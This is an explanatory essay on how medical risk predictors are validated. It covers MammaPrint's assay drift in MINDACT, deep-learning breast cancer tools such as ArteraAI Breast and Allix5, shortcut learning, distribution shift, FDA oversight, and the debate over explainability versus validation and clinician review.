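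The drift also made MINDACT's main result look a little firmer than it was. Among women at high clinical and low genomic risk who skipped chemotherapy, the lower end of the confidence interval for survival without distant metastasis was 92.5%, just above the required 92%. When Cardoso and colleagues excluded everyone who had enrolled during the shift, the estimate fell from 94.7% to 94.0% and the lower end to 91.5%, which would have missed the target. Having fewer patients widens the interval, but the excluded women may also have had better prospects than the rest. While the test was overstating risk, only women with especially favourable readings still got a low-risk result, so including them probably raised the survival estimate.

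The appendix also compares women who had chemotherapy with those who did not, again leaving out the period of the shift. Survival without distant metastasis was 2.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy, though chance could explain the gap. When the comparison also counted local recurrences and new cancers, the gap was 4.5 points and statistically significant. This analysis covers only patients treated according to the trial's rules, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, the unannounced change of one chemical affected how confidently doctors could tell these women to skip chemotherapy.

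### Why patient outcomes came too late

People found all of these faults without waiting to see what happened to patients. Statisticians exposed the first two by going back to the raw data. Agendia corrected the third in January 2010, when the women affected had been in the trial for eight months at most, so five-year survival cannot have revealed the fault.

Patients' outcomes might never have revealed the drift. In MINDACT, about 8.4% of women with a correct high-risk result died or had a distant metastasis within five years, compared with 3.3% of those with a correct low-risk result. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 patients and labels 520 of them high risk, but 160 of those 520 are really low risk, which is roughly what the shift would have produced. About 36 of the 520 would die or have a metastasis within five years, compared with 44 if every label were right. Chance alone would produce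 a shortfall that large about one time in ten. The high-risk group would have looked slightly healthier than expected after five years of follow-up, and few people would have suspected the test.

Counting high-risk results could have pointed to the problem much sooner. After correction, 36% of MINDACT's tumours were high risk. If 15 results in every 100 wrongly move from low to high, that share rises to 51%. Among 100 results, chance usually moves the share by no more than 10 percentage points, and the trial was testing about 120 tumours a month, so the rise could have been noticed within about a month. A rise could also mean that hospitals had started to send in more dangerous tumours, so it would only be a reason to investigate. Investigators could then extract RNA from the same tumour with the old and new solutions and compare the scores. This takes days and doesn't require knowing why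 the 70 genes predict relapse.

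## Does the same evidence work for deep-learning medical predictors?

Multigene tests now compete with deep-learning predictors, neural networks with many layers that estimate similar risks from images hospitals already make rather than from genes. ArteraAI Breast uses a microscope slide of the tumour. Allix5, from the company Clairity, uses a mammogram and can give a high risk even when the radiologist found nothing wrong. The developers of both compare scores with what later happened to patients, which is the same kind of evidence the makers of Oncotype DX offered.

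### Prognosis from a slide

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026 for people with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative early breast cancer and at most three affected lymph nodes. It had authorised Artera's prostate cancer version on 31 July 2025 as a new type of device. The breast version could then take an easier route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

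FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the breast version works. A laboratory uploads a scanned slide along with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. The software returns a score and the rate at which cancer spread to distant organs in earlier patients with similar scores. A score above 30 counts as high risk. Artera trained the model on stored slides from 8,549 patients in four trials. It used data from other patients to help set the cutoff, including 2,188 from NSABP B-14, the trial that Paik had used for Oncotype DX. Artera chose the cutoff partly for a statistical reason, to make both risk groups large enough to study.

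Artera then tested the locked model on 1,271 patients from three US sites:

| | Low risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 827 | 444 |
| Distant metastasis within 5 years | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Distant metastasis within 10 years | 2.8% | 16.6% |

This is good evidence of clinical validity, although 81% of the patients came from one site and only 45 had a metastasis within five years. It doesn't show who needs chemotherapy, because doctors had chosen the treatments. Of the 444 high scorers, 196 had chemotherapy, so 8.7% isn't a high scorer's risk without it. The FDA cleared the software for prognosis only.

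Stored slides from a randomised trial can also show whether a model predicts who benefits from a treatment. In 2023 Daniel Spratt and colleagues ran an earlier Artera model on slides from 1,594 men with prostate cancer who had been randomly assigned to radiotherapy with or without hormone treatment. Hormone treatment cut the hazard of distant metastasis by about two thirds in the third of men the model picked out, but made no clear difference in the others. Simon and colleagues recommended this archived-sample design for gene tests, and it works just as well for a neural network.

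No comparable evidence yet exists for chemotherapy in breast cancer. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2026) presents CTX, a slide-based model that forecasts each patient's outcome with and without chemotherapy. The researchers tested it on 1,994 patients. Where CTX predicted a benefit of at least two percentage points, patients who had chemotherapy had a hazard ratio for recurrence of 0.42 compared with those who did not. Where it predicted less, the ratio was 1.40, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 2.57. But treatment was not randomly assigned. The researchers reweighted the patients to make the two groups similar in age, tumour stage and other recorded facts, but this cannot correct for anything the records leave out. Many of the researchers work for Ataraxis AI, which developed the model.

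### Future cancer from a mammogram

Allix5 estimates a woman's chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. The FDA (2025) authorised it on 30 May 2025 as a prescription device for use after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram.

Clairity tested it on 77,511 mammograms from five sites that had supplied none of the training images. According to the agency's review, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, the AUC was 0.70. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and Clairity's goal, based on traditional risk questionnaires, was 0.64.

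Part of that figure comes from tumours that were already there. In 439 of the exams, the radiologist saw something suspicious and a biopsy within 90 days found cancer. These are only 0.6% of the exams, but leaving them out lowers the AUC to 0.66. It also exposes a fault in the highest scores. Among the tenth of women with the highest scores, the model predicted cancer in 8.7% on average, and 5.7% got it. The label now warns that scores above 5% may be too high. (The FDA thought this would do little harm, because guidelines already recommend extra screening or prevention at 1.7% or 3%.)

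Other companies have followed. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears First MRI-Derived AI Software for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, reports the clearance of TumorSight Risk, which combines MRI scans with pathology and clinical data. In November, DeepHealth announced clearance for Mammo Risk, the first such predictor for 3D mammograms. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that more than 90% of US mammography facilities now offer 3D imaging. Allix5, by contrast, accepts only directly acquired 2D images from two machine models.

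None of this evidence concerns clinical utility. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who points out that nobody knows whether more accurate risk prediction helps patients. Trials of drugs such as tamoxifen showed fewer breast cancer diagnoses in women at higher risk, but did not show fewer deaths from the disease. TAILORx and MINDACT tested what happened when a multigene score decided the treatment, but the deep-learning predictors have had no such trial.

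### A randomised trial of AI-supported screening

AI that helps radiologists find existing cancers has been tested in a large trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious spots.

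Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so AI helped find more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI was 12% lower, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not inferior on this measure, but not that it was better.

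The percentage of cancers detected can rise without a matching fall in interval cancers. These figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, so the AI group had roughly 80 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, but finding them still raises the percentage detected. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, screening would still have detected about 78% of its cancers.

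MASAI is strong evidence for this use of AI, but it doesn't apply to Allix5. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and order a biopsy, which shows within weeks whether it is cancer. Constance Lehman, the Harvard radiologist who runs Clairity, told the Radiological Society of North America that the model detects changes in breast tissue "that the human eye can't see". If so, a radiologist has nothing to check when the model makes a forecast, and five years may pass before anyone knows whether it was right.

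### What a network takes in

The Oncotype DX formula uses 16 readings, and its developers picked each gene from a list of candidates. A scanned slide offers far more for a model to use. ArteraAI's scanners record a pixel for every quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, so a piece of tissue measuring 2 by 1.5 centimetres fills 4.8 billion pixels. Biswas and colleagues describe a common way to turn these into a prediction:

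1. Software cuts the slide into small squares, each 224 pixels wide and 224 high.
2. A large network converts each square into a list of numbers. It learned to do this from more than two billion squares without any information about patients' outcomes. Training adjusted its weights until it gave similar lists for altered versions of the same piece of tissue.
3. A second network combines the lists from all the squares into one list for the whole slide.
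4. A third part merges that list with facts such as age and tumour size. Training on patients' outcomes then fits the weights that turn the result into a risk.

Nobody tells the networks which features of the tissue to use. The lists from the second step may describe the shape of cell nuclei, but they may just as well describe the shade of the dye or the make of the scanner. ArteraAI Breast also uses features learned without outcome labels. Its developers had 997 distant metastases to learn which features mattered, and very many different settings of the weights could fit that number of events.

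### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not connected to the outcome in the intended way. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. At the first, a referral centre, 340 show pneumonia, and at the second only 10 do. A model that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have an AUC of 0.79 on these images, because nearly all the pneumonia is at the first hospital. The hospital can be easy to identify from the X-ray, which may include a metal marker that staff place beside the patient, and each scanner processes images in its own way.

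John Zech and colleagues found this happening in 2018. About a third of their X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly. A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on held-back X-rays from those sources, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

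Like the ovarian cancer blood test, the pneumonia model looked better on held-back data than it was, and testing it at one more hospital was enough to show this. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), three FDA statisticians, warn against splitting one database at random into training and test sets in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. They recommend testing in other health systems and regions.

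Some shortcuts, however, work in every hospital. Staff everywhere tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. A model that recognises portable X-rays will therefore do fairly well wherever it is tested, but its predictions will mostly reflect that the patient is very ill, which doctors already know. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and concluded that tests at new hospitals cannot guarantee that a model relies on signs of disease. They mapped which parts of each image influenced the output and found that some networks were using text markers at the edges and the way patients held their shoulders.

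A negative control can sometimes expose a shortcut without anyone looking inside the model. Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, then trained and tested networks on what was left. The networks could still separate COVID-19 images from the others. No network can diagnose a lung disease from the border of an X-ray, so the images must have differed in some other way. Baggerly and Coombes used the same reasoning earlier, when they separated cancer samples from healthy ones using machine noise.

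The slide-based predictors can have the same problem. Frederick Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks could identify which hospital had supplied a tumour slide, even after software had standardised the colours. In 2025 Edwin de Jong and colleagues examined ten of the large networks that developers now use for the second step above. All ten strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. Only one treated slides as similar more because of the tissue's biology than because of the hospital, and the difference was slight. A predictor built on such a network doesn't have to use this information, but it can if the hospital helps to predict the outcome in the training data.

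Testing at sites outside its training trials therefore gave Artera stronger evidence than a larger test within those trials would have. The model could still be relying on a shortcut that works at all three sites.

### Attributes that doctors cannot see

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, with AUCs above 0.9, even on images from other hospitals. Radiologists cannot do this. The researchers tested obvious explanations such as body size and breast density, but these factors predicted race much less well. The networks could still identify race after filtering had degraded the images so much that experts could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

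A developer therefore cannot keep race out of a model by leaving it off the list of inputs. Suppose Black patients at one hospital had less follow-up, so its records missed some of their relapses. A network that can detect race might learn to give them lower risk scores, and those scores would look correct when tested against the same hospital's records.

Overall accuracy would not show this, but separate results for each group could, if the outcomes are reliable and the groups are big enough. The test of ArteraAI Breast included 140 Black patients. The FDA reports that among patients with high scores, 6.4% of Black patients and 20.1% of White patients had a distant metastasis within ten years. The score may overstate the risk for Black patients, but the 6.4% represents four people, and its confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 16.1%.

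With the prostate version, by contrast, 9.0% of Black men rated low risk had a distant metastasis within ten years, compared with 2.9% of other men rated low risk. A Black man with a low-risk rating may therefore be in more danger than the rating suggests. The evaluation included only 72 Black patients, and the FDA advises doctors to take the small number into account.

A lot more validation would resolve this. To detect a doubling of risk from 3% to 6% with reasonable reliability, researchers need about 750 patients in each group. ArteraAI Breast's test had 77 Black patients at low risk. Clairity had far more data on Black women, with 28,931 mammograms, 37% of the total. According to Innolitics, Allix5's AUC with current cancers excluded was 0.63 for Black women and 0.68 for White women. The figure for Black women is slightly below the goal of 0.64. Clairity's only formal test of that goal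 for Black women included current cancers, and Allix5 met it.

Validation by group can miss differences between patients, because someone must first think of the groups to compare. Few people would have checked whether a chest X-ray model treats patients differently by race if they had believed that X-rays contain no information about race. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to look for this information and found it.

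### Models that tie on the test and part ways later

Training seldom settles on a single answer. Suppose a model adds up two features of an image, $x_A$ and $x_B$, each with its own weight:

$\text{score} = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$

Suppose a model gives weight $w_A$ to $x_A$, a real sign of disease, and weight $w_B$ to $x_B$, a quirk of the local camera. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are equal in every training image, the score depends only on the sum $w_A + w_B$. A model with weights of 1 and 0 fits exactly as well as one with weights of 0 and 1, and no test on similar images can distinguish them. With a different camera, $x_B$ may be zero in every image. The first model still works as before, but the second gives everybody the same score.

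Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in 2020 and showed that it happens in practice. They trained the same network several times to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The resulting models did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

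Gene tests that predict about equally well overall can also give different results for individual patients, but a biologist can read two tests' gene lists and see that they differ. Two copies of a network differ in millions of weights even if they behave identically, so comparing the weights reveals little. Explanation methods are an uncertain substitute because different methods can give conflicting accounts of which inputs mattered to the same prediction, as İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*.

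More validation of the same kind cannot catch underspecification, because the models score equally well on it by definition. Tests under different conditions can reveal the differences between them, as the test with an unfamiliar camera did. Locking the model also helps, because patients then get the copy that passed the test. If the developer retrains it, even on the same data with the same method, the new copy may behave differently in a hospital where nobody has tested it.

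### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was validated on and the cases it is later used on. The problem is not limited to deep learning, since the best-known example involves a fairly simple formula. Epic, whose record system many US hospitals use, supplied them with a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

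A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggested one reason. When it counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to treat a patient for sepsis, the tool did no better than chance. Its scores had probably reflected the doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and drugs they ordered. Comparing the scores with outcomes at one outside hospital was enough to show that the tool performed badly, but to find the reason, someone had to examine what information it had at each moment. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before anyone published an independent test on this scale.

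A change in equipment can cause a shift even if the patients stay the same. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on mammograms from a British screening programme. At the maker's standard threshold, the system would have called back 48% of the women for more tests, while the programme called back 5%. Adjusting the threshold brought the system's rate down to 13%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. Counting positive results could have revealed this change, as it could have revealed MammaPrint's drift.

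Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj (2025), in *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine*, reviewed 108 articles from 2019 to 2024 and found reports that models trained at one institution performed inconsistently at others. Quality filters can hide this problem in published results. Chen and colleagues give the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as blurred. If many of the rejected photographs are actually difficult cases, the stricter app will look more accurate but leave more patients without an answer. Chen and colleagues suggest counting every rejected photograph as an error to see how low the accuracy could be.

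### What European oncologists ask for

In 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology published basic requirements for AI biomarkers, which it sorts into three classes. Class A tools automate something pathologists already do, such as counting stained cells. Class B tools estimate a known biomarker indirectly, for example by predicting from an ordinary slide which tumours have a particular genetic defect, so that a laboratory knows which ones to test. Class C tools are new biomarkers, either prognostic or treatment-predictive. The society asks for more evidence as the risk rises from A to C. Developers in every class must define the ground truth, report how well the tool performs against it, and show that the performance holds in other settings.

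The classes also differ in how quickly anyone can discover a mistake. A laboratory can check a class A or B result within days, by having a pathologist count the cells or by running the genetic test. No such check exists for a class C tool, so developers have to wait for patients' outcomes or find them in old records. ArteraAI Breast belongs to the prognostic part of class C, and CTX to the treatment-predictive part, where its non-randomised patients are a serious weakness.

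### How the FDA handles models that change

A locked model avoids the risks of retraining, but it cannot adapt when hospitals buy new equipment. US companies ordinarily need a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve some changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, a company uses the plan to describe the changes, specify how it will test each one and what results it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. If a change passes, the company can release it without another application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

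A plan may allow retraining, but the one for ArteraAI Breast keeps the model locked. It lets Artera add other FDA-cleared scanners and file formats after each passes the same tests as the first scanner. Artera says the plan for its prostate version also lets it add scanners without a further FDA submission.

Scanners deserve this attention. Three laboratories each scanned slides from 50 tumours five times on each of two scanner models. On one model, a borderline tumour came out as low risk in all five scans at one laboratory and high risk in all five at another. The FDA lists each tumour's average score on both models. If the tumthe numbering is the same in both lists, as the totals suggest, three of the 50 tumours changed risk group with the scanner model, and a fourth fell from 39.7 to 31.0, just above the cutoff. Most scores hardly changed, and an Oncotype DX score near a cutoff is uncertain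 too. But each new scanner could shift the scores a little further from those of the 1,271 patients whose outcomes are the basis for interpreting them. Tests that compare scanners can measure such a shift without waiting to see which patients relapse.

A change control plan covers only changes that the company makes. It would not have helped with the changed chemical that skewed MammaPrint's results or the upgrade to the British mammography machines, because other firms made those changes. The FDA relies on monitoring to catch the effects of such changes. Its order for Allix5 requires Clairity to check regularly how the model performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, and tell users the current results. Full outcomes for a woman screened today will not be available until 2031, and by then doctors may have altered her outcome by acting on her score. Monthly counts of high scores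 at each site would reveal a sudden shift much sooner, but they would not show whether the scores were still right.

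## Is validation enough, or is an explanation owed too?

A doctor must decide whether to act on a score from one of these predictors years before anyone can know if it was right. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two views on when acting on it is justified. On the Validation View, a doctor may use the output if the predictor has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

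Anyone with the formula can explain how an Oncotype DX score was calculated, but the formula doesn't explain why tumours with that score come back. The Explanation View requires an explanation of the score, but some of the arguments for it are about explaining the disease.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the dispute and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments so far don't make explanations necessary, provided a person makes the final decision.

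### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the argument for validation that later writers most often try to answer in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that if trials are a good enough reason to take these drugs, we should not reject an accurate predictor just because nobody can explain it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate models miss more disease (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*).

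London also points out that doctors' explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar case, in which doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms.

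The history of multigene tests supports London on this point. Oncologists were largely wrong about what Oncotype DX measured in the women who took it, but the trials didn't depend on their being right.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar position from the theory of knowledge. They argue that trust in an output can rest on the reliability of the process behind it. People can establish this by testing the system and examining its record, even if they can't follow each step. Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI to MRI scanners, which many doctors rely on without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen agree with the conclusion but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who read the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, about half of whose recommendations have only expert opinion behind them. (That shows that doctors put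 up with weak evidence, which is not much of a reason to accept more of it.)

### Is a predictor like a drug?

A lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but a predictor's output depends on the data each hospital feeds it. Thomas Grote, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, objects to the drug analogy for this reason. If researchers randomly assign patients to lithium or a placebo, they can credit the drug with any difference too large to be chance. Grote says results from drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, but a model may do badly in another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs it could not grade.

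Blackman and Veerapen reply that failures like this reflect the quality of a model and its training data, and that openness about how developers built the model would reveal the problem. They are right that explaining individual outputs would not have fixed the lighting. But their reply does not refute Grote's main point that a good trial result covers fewer situations for a predictor than for a drug.

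A predictor also helps a patient only if somebody acts on its output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a neural network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the human dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts during live calls did not identify significantly more arrests than those working without them. They seem to have mostly disregarded the alerts, though nobody has studied why. They may have distrusted a tool that gave no reasons, or been discouraged by its false alarms.

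Multigene tests are a better comparison than drugs in both respects. Their scores depend on the tissue and chemicals that go into them, as MammaPrint's drift showed, and they help only if someone acts on the result. MINDACT dealt with this by testing the 70 genes together with the laboratory that measured them, the cutoffs and the treatment that followed. If the Validation View requires this kind of evidence, it is stricter than it sounds, and a high AUC is far from enough to satisfy it.

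But the comparison is too favorable to neural networks. An unusual sample can distort only a few things in a formula with 16 inputs, all measured in one company's laboratory. A network that reads slides from many hospitals' scanners can go wrong in far more ways, so the same trial result would be weaker evidence of how it performs elsewhere.

### Carrying a result over to new patients

A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision. Berman Chan, another critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, says the doctor could decide against the drug if the trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with an AI system's training data in the same way. But the comparison works only for recorded facts, and the doctor has to know which of them matter.

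Suppose that 90% of the low scorers in a validation study finished their course of hormone tablets, and that 5% of these women relapsed, compared with 15% of those who stopped early. The study would report a relapse rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6% for low scorers. At a clinic where half the low scorers stop early, the rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. In general,

$P_{new}(relapse \mid low) = \sum_z P(relapse \mid low, z) \times P_{new}(z \mid low)$

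where $z$ is whatever differs between the two places, and the relapse rate for each value of $z$ is the same in both. Researchers can do this calculation only if they have thought to record $z$. Comparing ages and ethnic groups would not point them to it, but knowing how heavily Oncotype DX depends on oestrogen genes would.

Knowing the mechanism therefore helps people see which differences to check, and it can do so years before outcomes arrive. A ten-year study at the new clinic would also find the 10%, even if no one knew the reason. But a mistaken theory can misdirect the search, as the belief that the score mainly measured cell division could have done. The knowledge that helps here is about the disease and its treatment, and explaining one patient's score after the fact doesn't provide it.

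### Patients who have to choose

Holm's main argument for explanations concerns decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. In an example Holm takes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The system is very accurate and lists the side effects to expect, but her doctor can't tell her why it ranked this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks telling her about the system's record is not enough.

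Opponents reply that informed consent has never required doctors to explain a mechanism, only the risks and benefits. Doctors regularly treat people whose symptoms they can't explain. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

Much of the trouble in the mastectomy example comes from the form of the output. Wana knew chemotherapy would lower her risk by 1.6 percentage points, so she could weigh that against months of side effects. A patient given only a ranking can't do this. To rank double mastectomy first, the software or its developers must have weighed a lower risk of relapse against keeping one's breasts, and that decision is the patient's. If the system gave her the likely outcome of each option instead, she could choose for herself, and nobody would have to explain how the model works. Durán and Jongsma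 make a related point, blaming such problems on a lack of choice rather than on opacity. Holm likewise says that no statistical output can determine the right treatment, because that also depends on what the patient values.

Better outputs would not satisfy every patient. Chan argues that an explanation can help people accept an upsetting diagnosis and give them some dignity. Wana had the numbers and two tests that agreed, and she still wavered.

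### Patients who lose out to someone else

An explanation seems more clearly owed when a score decides who gets something scarce. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of donated livers. Most countries have ranked patients by their risk of dying soon, using a formula based on three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 facts about the donor and the recipient, but people can still see how much weight each one has. Neural networks may predict better which transplants will last, but they don't show how much each fact counted. Leaving out a patient's occupation or place of residence may not stop it from affecting the score, as with race in chest X-rays.

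Rueda and colleagues argue that a patient who is passed over for a liver transplant, and who may die as a result, can fairly ask what the decision depended on. They worry less about opacity when there are enough livers for everyone on the list.

The opposing view is that fairness requires good reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it, and that institutions can offer both without an explainable tool. Rueda and colleagues cite a study of public attitudes in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to choose accuracy when scarce medical treatments were at stake. Most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, although they put explanations first in criminal justice. As Rueda and colleagues say, a majority can't settle an ethical dispute, and most people who answer such questions haven't recently been refused a transplant.

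This argument is weak for Oncotype DX, because a woman who skips chemotherapy takes nothing from anyone else. It is much stronger for a tool like nH Predict, because an insurer saves money each time it denies care.

### Can anyone supply the explanation?

Many post-hoc explanations of AI predictions from medical images are heat maps, which colour the areas that most affected the prediction. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what about it mattered. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) call this the interpretability gap. A radiologist who notices a shadow there will probably assume that the shadow was the reason for the prediction, since people tend to take an explanation as confirming what they already see.

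The explanation may also be wrong about the model. Boris Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because the reasons in them need not be the ones that produced the prediction. Mayo (2022) quotes this in *The AI/ML Wars*, along with a complaint by Ghassemi and colleagues that people rarely test how well explanations perform.

In an experiment that Hildt describes, Hamza Ahmed Shad and colleagues trained three networks to grade dementia from brain scans, and each was right more than 82% of the time. They then applied LIME, a method that alters parts of an image, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to those changes. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME's approximations may have been poor, and a doctor looking at the highlighted scans could not tell which.

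Holm replies that a simplified account can still be a real explanation. The ideal gas law helps people understand how gases behave, even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The comparison is fair, but physicists have measured where that law becomes inaccurate. Holm accepts that post-hoc methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. If so, explanations need validation too and cannot substitute for it.

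The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by starting with models that people can understand. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as laboratory results. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

In a well-known case that supports this approach, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Researchers could spot the problem in a model whose rules they could read. London replies that the model correctly predicted what it was built to predict, and that it should be validated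 for the exact decision it will inform. That would work, but someone first has to notice that predicting who will die under existing care is different from deciding who can safely go home.

Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument that explainability can never improve performance. Let $F$ be all possible models for a task, $I$ the interpretable ones among them and $A(f)$ the accuracy of model $f$ on future patients. Then

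$\max_{f \in I} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$

because the best model in part of a set cannot beat the best model in the whole set. This is true, but nobody knows how to find the best possible model. Developers get whatever their training method finds in limited data, and a search through a larger set is more likely to settle on a model that fits quirks of those data. The interpretable model may then do better on new patients. Rudin's rule has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone to settle this in general, since developers would only have to build both kinds and compare them.

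### The doctor as a failsafe

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and that patients can't rely on such reviews.

The article describes a hypothetical case in which a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. Overriding the tool takes extra paperwork and reassurance, and if the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the specialist may be liable. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the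 US medical boards' 2024 policy, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI".

Doctors may be poor at noticing when a tool goes wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Some physicians had to form their own opinion before they saw the system's answer, a common suggestion for preventing over-reliance, but in the last stage they were less accurate than the others (52% compared with 65%). This was a laboratory task, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

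The physicians also did worse than the system when it was working well. To end up at 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct answers. A reviewer can therefore do harm as well as good. Suppose a share $e$ of a system's outputs is wrong, and a doctor corrects a share $c$ of those errors but wrongly overrides a share $o$ of the correct outputs. Review reduces the number of errors only if

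$e \times c > (1 - e) \times o$

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the doctor catches half of its errors, the doctor can override about 5.6% of its correct outputs before adding more errors than they remove. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on some complex medical reasoning tasks. This low limit may help to explain why. Errors also get harder to catch as they become rarer because clinicians grow less vigilant, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

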